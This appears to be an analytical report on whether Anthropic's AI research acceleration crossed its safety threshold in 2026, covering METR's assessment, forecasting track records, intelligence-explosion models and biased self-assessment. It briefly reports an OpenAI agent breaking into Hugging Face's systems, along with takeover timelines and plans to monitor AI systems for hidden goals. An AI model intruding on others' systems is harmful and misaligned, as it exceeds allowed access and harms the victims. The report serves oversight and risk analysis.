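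The two findings are compatible because the second part of the threshold measures how fast Anthropic's models are improving, while the risk on a given day depends on what the models can already do and how well the company controls them. AI can double the pace of research by writing code and running experiments while people still choose the direction and check the results. In September, Anthropic judged Mythos 5.1 to be well below its human researchers and engineers. METR (2026) was uncertain about the stronger Mythos 5.2, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

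An early warning threshold is also meant to be crossed while risk is still low. But after a crossing, a judgment that risk is low goes out of date sooner, because the remaining gap closes in half the time or less. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. By Davidson's stricter standard, a company whose overall progress has doubled may already have no safety margin left.

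METR called a crossing "plausible", but most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned toward thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by July 15. Anthropic has acted before without deciding that a crossing was probable. It turned on its stronger protections against biological weapons for Claude Opus 4 when it could not rule out a crossing. In August 2026, it privately thought it plausible that its acceleration exceeded a factor of 2, but publicly concluded that it had not crossed the threshold. By the standard it used for Opus 4, it should have treated the threshold as crossed.

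The difference has a practical reason. Anthropic had its protections against biological weapons ready and could turn them on for one model. Crossing the AI research threshold affects how the whole company works, so a false alarm would be more disruptive. Missing a real crossing would also do more harm.

### A single jump or a lasting change?

Critics of METR's estimate point to Mythos Preview, which was so much better than earlier models that it alone could have made the trend look faster. Suppose an index normally rises by 15 points a year, and one model adds an extra 5 points. Over the six months around that jump, the index rises by 12.5 points, which is equivalent to 25 points a year, or 1.67 times the normal pace. Over two years that include the same jump, it rises by 35 points, or only 1.17 times the normal pace. If the apparent acceleration was a single jump, this ratio should shrink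 as newer models extend the record.

The opposite seems to have happened. The estimate rose from 1.7 in the Haiku card to METR's 1.9, which includes newer internal models. METR and Anthropic may have analyzed the data differently, so the new models may not explain all of the rise, but it is still good evidence against a step at Mythos with no other change. Mowshowitz concedes that one could make a case for such a step from the public models alone.

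A jump followed by a smaller acceleration is harder to dismiss. In dprkay's version of METR's chart, which includes a jump at Mythos, the slope afterward is 1.63 times the earlier one. Researchers also need time to learn to use a better model, and training its successors takes months. When dprkay allowed ten weeks for this, the ratio rose to 1.69. If this account is right, Anthropic's pace was nearer 1.5 times normal for much of 2026 and reached double only recently. That fits well with METR's two publications, which suggest that Anthropic had probably not crossed the threshold by July but find a doubling in October.

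dprkay also considers explanations that give AI a smaller role or none. Two of the eleven researchers quoted by METR mentioned hiring. The error bars on the scores are very wide, so the apparent change in slope might be partly noise. The index might also behave oddly because people write new benchmarks in response to the latest models. METR's finding on training compute rules out only one of the alternatives to AI.

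Cotra, by contrast, concludes from METR's assessment and the text of the policy that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the redacted evidence. She considers the assessment the most important news about AI risk in the past couple of years, more important than the Hugging Face attack.

Her conclusion is stronger for October than for July. The best argument for it is that the threshold includes acceleration the company expects. A company running at about 1.9 times its old pace, with no bottleneck in sight and AI doing more of its research each month, should expect to pass 2 times. The exact value of the latest estimate therefore matters much less. Anthropic decided the question on this basis a few days later.

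### Anthropic's determination in November

On November 9, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2. It wrote in the system card that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day it amended its prospectus again. Zinner reports that Anthropic now considered the threshold met. The company based this on its overall pace of progress and its expectations for future models, and not on its observations of current ones. It also removed the earlier statement that no current model exceeded the threshold.

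Mowshowitz objected strongly to the system card's verdict, which came only days after METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about 1.9 times as fast as before. Zinner thinks the two documents can both be right, because one is about a single model and the other about the direction of the company's research. They can, but that makes the verdict a poor answer to the more important question of whether Anthropic's progress had crossed the threshold. Pace of improvement can only be measured across a series of models, so no single model can meet that part of the threshold. A developer that assesses only one model at a time could keep finding that none has crossed the threshold even after its overall progress has.

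The determination is useful because Anthropic made it without waiting for proof. Anthropic noted in the filing that much of its evidence comes from lagging indicators. It had included expected acceleration in the threshold so that it wouldn't have to wait for those indicators, and it relied on that provision in November.

In the filing, Anthropic did not specify which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when, all of which readers would need to know to evaluate the forecast. Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. A reader who followed Anthropic's safety publications but not its financial filings would have seen only its conclusion about Mythos 5.2.

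Anthropic has said that it is still assessing the data and "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold, and that more reports will follow. Under its policy for this situation, the company aims to record all critical AI development activity and use AI to look for insider threats from both staff and AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research and systematic tests of whether its models have goals it did not intend. It wants its internal testers to become better at finding ways around its safeguards than all the participants in its established bug-bounty programs combined.

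### What outsiders could know

Before November 5, people outside the company had only Anthropic's statements and its public models to go on. The public models were consistent with a wide range of views. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt, who studies this question closely, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration either.

Public models also lag behind a company's internal work. METR had finished its pre-release observations of Mythos 5.2 by September 23, but Anthropic didn't release the model until November 9, nearly seven weeks later. At about 29 points a year, AECI rises by almost 4 points in that time. Models that are never released, such as Model 2, never enter the public record. The difference in scores is sometimes small. dprkay found that two of the internal models on METR's chart differed by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, or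 about three weeks of progress, from public models with the same dates. Outsiders are more limited by having fewer data points from which to estimate a slope, and by lacking the latest ones.

Outside tests of public models will probably become less useful. On November 20, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented METR's evidence from such tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and concluded that the abilities relevant to AI R&D were also getting harder to measure.

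METR's assessment gave outsiders a much better estimate, but few means of checking it. Under their agreement, Anthropic could redact any information that was not already public, and METR could disclose that it had done so and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. METR published its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them, including forecasts for future models and the analysis of possible bottlenecks. One Anthropic researcher told METR about a preferred explanation that did not involve AI, but Anthropic redacted the explanation itself.

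Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR did not endorse the redactions. According to Brinsa, it complained that they left readers relying on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal".

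The reason for the redactions is serious. If Anthropic had found a way to double its pace, a full account of the method could help every competitor do the same, which would increase the danger. But a company would also want to protect this information for commercial reasons, and outsiders can't tell which motive decided any particular redaction. The argument for redaction is weakest for summary figures, because a rival would learn very little from a ratio of 1.97 or from the probability that Anthropic gave to having crossed the threshold.

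Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that the redacted evidence supports acceleration more strongly than the public evidence does. That may be right, since METR's overall judgment is slightly higher than its main estimate from AECI. But METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to combine it, so the missing pages might not settle the matter. Mowshowitz supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena the material, which would let officials examine it without publishing it for competitors to see.

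Anthropic still deserves credit for letting METR visit. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August document, praises the company for disclosing a lot that it did not have to, some of it alarming. Without METR's visit, the public would not have learned how close the figure described as "less than a factor of 2" was to 2. But the visit depended on an invitation, and no other developer has published an equally detailed outside assessment of its acceleration.

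Anthropic privately estimated that on July 15 it was progressing at just under twice its old pace, but the public didn't learn this until November 5, almost four months later. At that pace, the company made as much progress during the delay as it would previously have made in more than seven months.

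## How well have forecasts of dangerous capability done?

Anthropic's determination in November that it had met its threshold was partly a forecast, because it relied in part on what the company expected from future models. Forecasters commonly use four methods. They can extend a trend, such as the growth of time horizons. They can predict an unmeasured score from a related measure, for example by estimating a new model's time horizon from its score on a capability index. They can ask experts, or superforecasters, who have an excellent record on world events but often know little about AI. Or they can simulate progress with a mathematical model in which better AI speeds up the research that leads to better AI.

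Since 2022, forecasters have mostly underestimated how fast AI would progress. When they have overestimated it, they have mainly done so for work outside benchmarks.

### When will a model manage a month of work?

Suppose a developer wants to know when a model will be able to do a month of skilled work as a single task. In March 2026, METR put the 50 percent time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. A working month is about 167 hours, and the number of doublings needed to get there is

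log₂(167 / 16) ≈ 3.4

At the recent pace of one doubling every 105 days, going from 16-hour tasks to month-long tasks would take about a year, so a model would reach them around March 2027. At the older pace of one doubling every seven months, it would take about two years, until March 2028. Both dates may be too late, because the 16-hour starting point is a lower bound. When METR introduced the measure in 2025, it projected month-long tasks between late 2028 and early 2031, so even the later of the new dates is several months before that range begins.

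A model that fails half the time is too unreliable for much work. At 80 percent success, Mythos Preview's horizon was only 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The horizon would have to double 5.75 times to reach a working month, which would happen in late 2027 at the faster pace and mid-2029 at the slower one.

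Growth could also fall back to the seven-month trend. *METR Time Horizons* considers this case, which might arise if developers can't keep scaling up reinforcement learning so quickly for much more than another year. Even then, two years at the faster pace would have put models about two years ahead of the old trend.

The choice of tasks matters even more than the pace. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* tentatively put the 50 percent horizon for large, easily checked programming tasks at between a month and several years, as of March 1, 2026. But Greenblatt guessed a horizon of about five hours for a random sample of engineering work inside an AI company, weighted by value, in *My picture of the present in AI* (2026).

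Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a similar objection using data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80 percent success, the horizons extrapolated from capability scores are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or almost a year and a half at the faster pace. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied, so the gap widened.

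Converting capability scores into horizons may account for part of this gap. In spring 2026, Todd used Anthropic's index to predict an 80 percent horizon of about six hours for Mythos Preview, nearly twice what METR then measured. Even if all the converted horizons are twice too long, the gap is still about 17-fold. A developer that wants to know when AI will automate its own research should therefore extrapolate from its own staff's tasks and use METR's trend mainly as a check.

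### Forecasts that came too late

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, held a tournament in 2022 for 169 superforecasters and experts in various fields. By the time the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The table shows the probability each group gave to what AI went on to achieve.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
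|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

All four results depended on how fast language models improved, so this is closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones. The same people expected far more progress in green hydrogen and carbon capture than there was, so general pessimism about technology doesn't explain the mistake. Across all the resolved questions, even the median of everyone's forecasts did no better than a simple program that extended the current trend. The institute also found no relationship between people's accuracy on these questions and their views on the risk of human extinction, so a good short-term record doesn't help a developer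 decide whose long-term warnings to trust.

The institute's newer panel made a similar mistake with time horizons. When its survey began on April 20, 2026, the longest horizon at 80 percent success was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos Preview. The older doubling time of seven months gives 3.4 hours for the end of 2026, while the recent one of 105 days gives about 8. The typical forecast was therefore consistent with expecting progress to return soon to its old pace.

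In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) admits to partly making this mistake, since many of Todd's 2025 forecasts were about halfway between the old trend and the faster one. For example, Todd predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI had reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. Todd had also treated equal gains in points as equal amounts of progress. On a steady trend, a score takes about as long to rise from 2 to 4 percent as from 10 to 20 percent, so a low score can become a high one much sooner than it seems.

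AI researchers have done badly on the longest forecasts. In December 2024, more than 1,000 of them were surveyed on when AI would first solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, and their median estimate was about 2054. Todd dates the first such solution to September 2026. Researchers' median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do, moved from 2061 in a survey published in 2018 to 2047 in one from 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) leaves open whether researchers were learning from real progress or following an old habit of placing AGI 15 to 25 years ahead.

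### Forecasts that came too early

Some people expected faster progress than occurred. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalled having thought it plausible that models would reach a 50 percent horizon of eight hours by August 2025. Horizons were doubling about every 135 days that year, faster than the 185 days of 2024 but slower than Greenblatt had thought possible. Models passed eight hours by March 2026, at most about seven months after that date.

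Company leaders have also tended to expect capabilities sooner than they arrived. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous website, had settled five well-known predictions by September 2026 and judged four wrong. The four included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Amodei's that it would write 90 percent of code. The site picks the most prominent predictions, which are probably less accurate than average. Todd's rule of thumb is that what leaders promised within six months took six to eighteen months. Amodei's prediction roughly fits, since Claude was writing more than 80 percent of Anthropic's code by May 2026.

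The most detailed early forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. In it, AI takes over all coding at a leading company and then develops into superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that the measurable predictions were coming true at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, an estimate Lifland and Kokotajlo raised to 75 percent in July. For example, the scenario predicted that the best score on a software engineering benchmark would reach 85 percent by mid-2025, but the actual figure was 74.5 percent. OpenAI's revenue, however, was slightly ahead of the prediction.

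In November, the project compared METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration with *AI 2027* and found that AI was speeding up research about as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later. The scenario had therefore underestimated progress on the prediction most relevant to recursive self-improvement, even though it overestimated progress on most of its measurable predictions. A developer would have been wrong to dismiss it because of its early grades.

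### Biology tests and laboratory work

Forecasts about biological weapons have been wrong in both directions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts and 22 top forecasters on the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most participants did not expect AI to do this until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 did it in April 2025, within months of the survey.

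A later group of forecasters predicted the result of the laboratory trial in which novices attempted the steps for making a virus. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports that the median forecaster expected 27 percent of the novices with AI to succeed, and 12 percent of those with only the internet. In fact, 5.2 percent of those with AI and 6.6 percent of those with only the internet succeeded. Virologists overestimated the most, expecting 40 percent of the novices with AI to succeed, while superforecasters expected 16 percent. The groups of forecasters were small, so this ranking is uncertain.

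The first study's higher risk estimate depended on the assumption that good answers to virology questions would make an attack more likely. The laboratory trial somewhat weakens that assumption. After seeing the results, forecasters slightly lowered their median estimate of the yearly risk of a major human-caused outbreak, from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. They said their estimate would rise to 0.7 percent if a future trial found that 25 percent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 percent without it.

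Expert advice on biology is probably still useful for choosing safeguards. The median expert in the first study put the yearly risk at 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. That estimate fell to 0.4 percent if AI companies stopped people from bypassing their models' safeguards and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

### What people expected of 2026

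Few people expected AI to speed up AI research as much as it seems to have done in 2026. Greenblatt estimated in April that AI was making overall progress 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, and Todd's estimate was about 1.2. In August, the AI Futures Project's most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be making progress at least 1.7 times as fast by November. METR's later findings imply a speedup of about 1.7 times.

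Insiders' public estimates were not obviously better. In February Amodei estimated 15 to 20 percent, and in April Anthropic still described the effect as well short of a doubling. Jack Clark, another Anthropic co-founder, was more worried about where this was leading. In May he wrote in *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) that he had reluctantly concluded that AI research would soon be automated from end to end.

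Greenblatt's and METR's estimates may both be right, because one is for the spring and the other for the autumn. If so, AI's contribution grew several-fold in about six months, and forecasts of its size at any given time go out of date almost immediately.

An earlier study by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) asked about a larger acceleration. It surveyed eight people with experience in AI research or forecasting and ten superforecasters. They estimated the probability that, in some two-year period before 2029, AI would make as much progress as it had in the six years from 2018 to the start of 2024, which means moving at three times the earlier pace. The experts' median was 20 percent and the superforecasters' was 8 percent. The last possible period is 2027 and 2028, so the answer depends on the average pace in those years. A developer already moving at double the earlier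 pace would average triple if it sped up steadily to four times by the end of 2028. Anthropic's doubling is measured from a different baseline, but it makes 8 percent look low.

The two groups came closer when METR asked them to suppose that AI could outperform human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects. The superforecasters' median rose to 18 percent, while the experts' barely moved, to 20.5 percent. They still disagreed about how acceleration would affect the world. Superforecasters put the chance of each extreme outcome, such as another disaster on the scale of COVID-19, below 0.5 percent, while experts put each above 18 percent. That gap did not close even when they supposed that progress had sped up threefold or tenfold.

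### Does acceleration compound?

If AI's speedup of research keeps compounding, forecasts based on today's pace greatly underestimate future progress. Cotra assumed this compounding when she extended the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic, and she got superintelligence within a year, though she calls this the naive extrapolation.

The result is sensitive to the starting figures. Suppose AI made progress 1.2 times as fast in May 2026 and 1.7 times as fast in November. AI's addition to the normal pace then grew from 0.2 to 0.7, doubling every 3.3 months. At that rate, progress will be three times as fast as without AI by April 2027. If the November figure was 1.3 instead, the addition is doubling only every ten months, and progress will take more than two years from November to become three times as fast.

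The AI Futures Project tried several methods in November. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts when there will be a "superhuman AI researcher", defined as the point where a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers without AI.

| Method | Forecast date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research judgment in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
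| Extend the growth in speedups that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Extend the growth in AI's share of Anthropic's research | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speedup per point of the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Simulate the feedback loop, keeping only runs that reach a speedup of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

All of the forecasters now expect this point in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will follow before 2028. As recently as August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress among them, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at only 50 percent. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes similar revisions by others, including the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months.

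The close agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them use METR's findings or figures from Anthropic. The forecasters also have to decide how much AI ability is enough. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo cut the 80 percent time horizon he thought automating coding would require from three years to one. With horizons doubling every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) acknowledges that it isn't clear which horizon is right, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

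The AI Futures Project's model had given the result less than a 4 percent chance, and the project mainly concluded that the model was wrong. But a result that surprising is also a reason to doubt the measurement, especially one as uncertain as METR's. A reasonable forecaster would move toward earlier dates, though not as far as someone who took the 1.7 figure as certain.

### What could slow the feedback loop

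The most careful public treatment of these questions is a white paper from September 2026 by researchers including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Clark and Pachocki. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, consider what would happen after AI takes over all AI research, if the supply of chips stays roughly constant. They use this equation:

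d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

*A* is the quality of AI software, and *E* is the amount of research labor. λ measures how much adding labor helps, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Once AI does all the research, *E* grows in proportion to *A*, so the growth rate of *A* is proportional to *A*^(λ−β). Progress speeds up if *r* = λ/β is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

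Historical data on three fields of AI research gave central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9. With the paper's average values of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, each doubling of software quality takes 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, and by then progress is more than ten times as fast as today.

If *r* were 1, the same nine doublings would take 40 months and progress would not speed up. For one of the three fields, the 90 percent interval extends down to an *r* of 0.73, at which nine doublings would take about eight years with the same β. Most of the evidence favors acceleration, but the intervals for two of the three fields include values below 1.

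Chan and colleagues also say that *r* might be lower than these estimates because the data come from years when computing power was growing rapidly, so some of the progress attributed to software may have come from chips. However, most estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining, and including them would raise *r*. Researchers have also checked the equation only against growth of a few percent a year, far below the rates it predicts here.

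Chips could limit the loop in another way if research experiments have to grow in step with frontier training runs. In that case, the limited data suggest that software alone cannot cause an explosion. Nobody knows whether experiments have to grow this way, because researchers can sometimes predict from very small ones what will work at full scale. The supply of internet text is also growing too slowly to sustain even the current pace beyond 2028. Developers can partly replace this text with tasks that a computer checks automatically, which are easier to create for AI research than for biology.

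Training time is the clearest limit on the most extreme forecasts. In the paper's example, the third doubling already takes less than three months and the ninth about two weeks, while a frontier training run can take three months or more. If each doubling needed its own three-month run, progress could never be more than 1.5 times as fast as at the start. But one run might bring several doublings, and a company can keep improving the same model after pretraining. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) argues more generally that growth cannot head toward infinity within a finite time unless the time for one trip around the loop rapidly approaches zero. Growth could still be faster than exponential without such a rapid fall in loop time.

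Chan and colleagues judged that AI's contribution was not yet large enough for an explosion, but was probably getting close. A developer could measure the limits they list by recording how much computing power its experiments need as its models grow, how long its training runs take, and which research tasks AI still can't do. Anthropic redacted the analysis of its own possible bottlenecks, so outside forecasters still have to guess at these measurements.

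### From capability to effects

Forecasts of capability don't show when AI will change the world outside the companies that build it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organizational change than on capability. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously, but don't assume it will lead to superintelligence. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones.

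Forecasters greatly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof, and greatly overestimated how much it would help novices in a laboratory. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on economic growth or employment by now.

Slow adoption offers less protection against some of the dangers developers watch for. An AI agent that breaks into another company's systems, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, doesn't have to wait for anyone to reorganize their work. AI companies also adopt their own tools unusually fast, as the rise in AI's share of Anthropic's research shows.

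A better reason to doubt the earliest dates is that models do worse on open-ended tasks than on checkable ones. Choosing what to research is open-ended, and METR's estimate for Anthropic covers only well-specified tasks. A developer can test for this gap by giving its best internal model open-ended, month-long research projects. METR's experts and superforecasters came closest to agreeing on projects of this kind.

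## Why might a developer misread its own position?

A developer could run every test and keep every record described so far and still misjudge its position, because the people interpreting the evidence work for a company that has a stake in the answer. Staff misjudge their own productivity even without such a motive. An institution's errors are harder to correct than an individual's because the colleagues who might notice a mistake are often under the same pressure.

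### What a crossed threshold costs

Crossing a threshold brings expense and delay, so a developer has an obvious reason to find that its model is still below one. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack and the first signs that Astra might be Critical, OpenAI reported that it had halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned run remained on hold, and many other jobs could not resume until they met stricter security rules. The company acknowledged "great cost and delays" to its frontier research. Its new monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors, so with a fixed supply of chips the company can do only about 83 percent as much of that work (1 ÷ 1.2).

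These burdens begin abruptly at the threshold, while danger increases gradually. Speeding up progress by a factor of 2.03 is hardly riskier than by a factor of 1.97, but only the first counts as a doubling under Anthropic's policy. A company therefore gains most from a favorable judgment when the evidence is close to the threshold, which is also when honest people can most easily disagree.

A developer can underestimate its own acceleration even if nobody lies. Suppose the true acceleration is 2.0 and analysts produce five equally reasonable, independent estimates, each with a typical error of 0.3 in either direction. Managers who average the five will be right on average, but if they adopt the lowest, perhaps because its method seems the most careful, they will report about 1.65 on average. METR's results for Anthropic varied widely depending on the assumptions METR used, so a company could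 choose among very different estimates. It can remove most of this bias by choosing a method before anyone sees the results.

Delay costs a company more when it has competitors. A company that waits a month loses a month's sales if it has no rivals, but it may lose customers permanently if a rival is close behind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warned that commercial incentives could spur a "race to the bottom" that makes AI's risks more acute. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that month that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with other developers. However, in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, Siddiqui (2026) noted that rivals might find it hard to agree.

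Investors add to the pressure, because if a model is too dangerous to release, the company has paid for a product it can't sell. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that when Amodei called for a slowdown, Anthropic was winning the race, preparing to sell shares, and boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. But selling shares also encourages candor, as when Anthropic made its plainest admission about its AI research threshold in a prospectus.

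The people responsible for revenue and release dates feel these pressures most, and they also decide whether uncertain evidence is worrying enough to act on. This is a normal way to run a company. At OpenAI, for example, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can approve or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees them.

### Reasons to exaggerate

Companies can also gain from sounding alarmed. When a company warns that its model is dangerously capable, it also tells customers and investors that the model is capable. Ambitious researchers may want to work where they think the most important systems are being built. These motives are plausible, but the evidence for them is mostly guesswork about what executives are thinking.

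Critics also accuse AI companies of exaggerating to influence regulation. At the end of November, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. They included mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators working inside the companies, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model could help develop the next one. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that leading firms shape an industry's rules to suit themselves. He argued that such rules impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially labs with a single family of models, but can't work for the many small custom models that businesses use (quoted in VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

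The arithmetic behind this is sound. If compliance costs $20 million a year, it takes 0.1% of revenue at a company that brings in $20 billion and all of it at one that brings in $20 million. Lawmakers can exempt small developers, as California does with its limit on training operations. But VandeHei and Allen also report that safety advocates think smaller models pose risks too, especially those that people can download and modify. An exemption broad enough to answer Sacks's objection would also cover some of those models.

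Besides objecting to particular rules, David Sacks told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that he thinks the fears are "becoming a panic". *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that he also suggested a researcher's resignation from Anthropic had been "orchestrated". But he doesn't oppose caution as such. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he told the companies to slow down without asking for anything in return, and that he would rely on product liability to discipline them instead of an approval system.

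A suspected motive is a good reason to examine the proposed rules closely, but it is weak evidence of how dangerous the models are, since a company can profit from a true warning as well as a false one. Warnings also hurt companies politically. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported that by October, people in Washington had come to see AI leaders as a serious political liability.

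The two sets of incentives mostly affect different statements. A general warning does a company little harm and may bring it influence, while a finding that its latest model has crossed a threshold can harm it a great deal. The same company could therefore exaggerate the danger of AI in general and understate the danger of its newest model. Eleven days after Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1's effect on its research was on trend, Amodei argued for a slowdown, partly because AI had been advancing so fast since about the summer. Both statements can be true, since the trend was already steep, but the second would alarm a reader far more. A developer's admission that a particular model has crossed a line deserves more weight than a general warning, and its report that a model is safely below the line deserves less.

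### Banks that estimated their own risk

AI companies have published too few self-assessments for anyone to measure a bias in them, but banks have produced a very large number. International rules require a bank to hold capital, a cushion of its owners' money, in proportion to the riskiness of its loans, and let many banks estimate that riskiness with their own models. Regulators divide the bank's capital by its risk-weighted assets, a total in which risky loans count for more. A bank with $8 of capital and $100 of risk-weighted assets has a ratio of 8 percent. If its model reduces the risk-weighted total to $80, the ratio rises to 10 percent, even though the bank has no more capital and its borrowers are no safer.

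A bank that has to show its risk figures to investors and regulators may choose its model with them in mind, which can bias the estimates (Colliard, 2015). Risk models can be wildly wrong even without this bias. In August 2007, Goldman Sachs had several losses in a row that, according to its models, should each have happened once in 10^135 years. These losses don't prove that anyone chose the models for their comforting answers. Testing whether banks do that requires comparing different banks, or banks under different rules.

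German banks moved to model-based regulation in stages. *The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) used records of individual loans to compare those under the new system with those still under the old one. A 2014 version of the paper found that the banks' estimates of default rates were too low by 0.5 to 1 percentage points, so a bank that predicted defaults on 2 percent of its loans would have had defaults on 2.5 to 3 percent. Loans made under the new system defaulted more often and lost more money, yet the banks gave them lower risk weights. The banks also charged more interest on these loans, which suggests that they knew about the extra risk when they set prices. The published version found that banks with more to gain from underreporting did more of it.

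*Banks' incentives and inconsistent risk models*, by Plosser and Santos, came closer to a controlled comparison by looking at large loans shared by several banks. Each bank makes its own estimate of the chance that the borrower will default, so any difference between estimates for the same borrower must come from the banks. Banks with less capital, which had the most to gain from a low estimate, reported lower risk, even after allowing for lasting differences between banks. The effect was stronger for large, risky and opaque loans. In a working paper, Plosser and Santos put the largest gap across a whole portfolio at one percentage point, enough to raise a typical bank's main capital ratio by as much as a third. In the example above, that would take the ratio from 8 percent to nearly 11.

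The banks with little capital also produced less useful estimates. Their risk figures explained less of the variation in the interest rates they charged, so the figures left out some of what the banks knew about borrowers when they set those rates. A developer likewise risks leaving out some of what it knows if it bases internal decisions on its public verdict. Anthropic at least kept its public and internal assessments separate in August, when its private report was more precise than its public one.

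Banks differ from AI developers in ways that limit the comparison. Researchers can check banks' predictions against the loans that default each year, but no AI catastrophe has happened, so a developer's estimate of the risk could be far too low without anyone being able to prove it. Regulators also wrote the banks' rules, so banks could reduce their capital requirements only by changing the estimates or the loans. AI developers write their own thresholds and can change those instead, as Anthropic did when it narrowed its threshold for AI research. And a bank gains nothing by exaggerating how risky its borrowers are, whereas an AI company sometimes gains from alarm. The size of the banks' bias therefore can't be applied to AI, but it is still relevant that expert institutions, working with good data under supervision, gave lower estimates when high ones were expensive.

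METR's visit to Anthropic is the closest AI equivalent to two banks assessing the same loan, because both organizations estimated Anthropic's acceleration. Their estimates were close, which is evidence against a large bias in Anthropic's private estimate. But METR worked mostly from data that Anthropic supplied, so the two estimates were much less independent than those of two banks.

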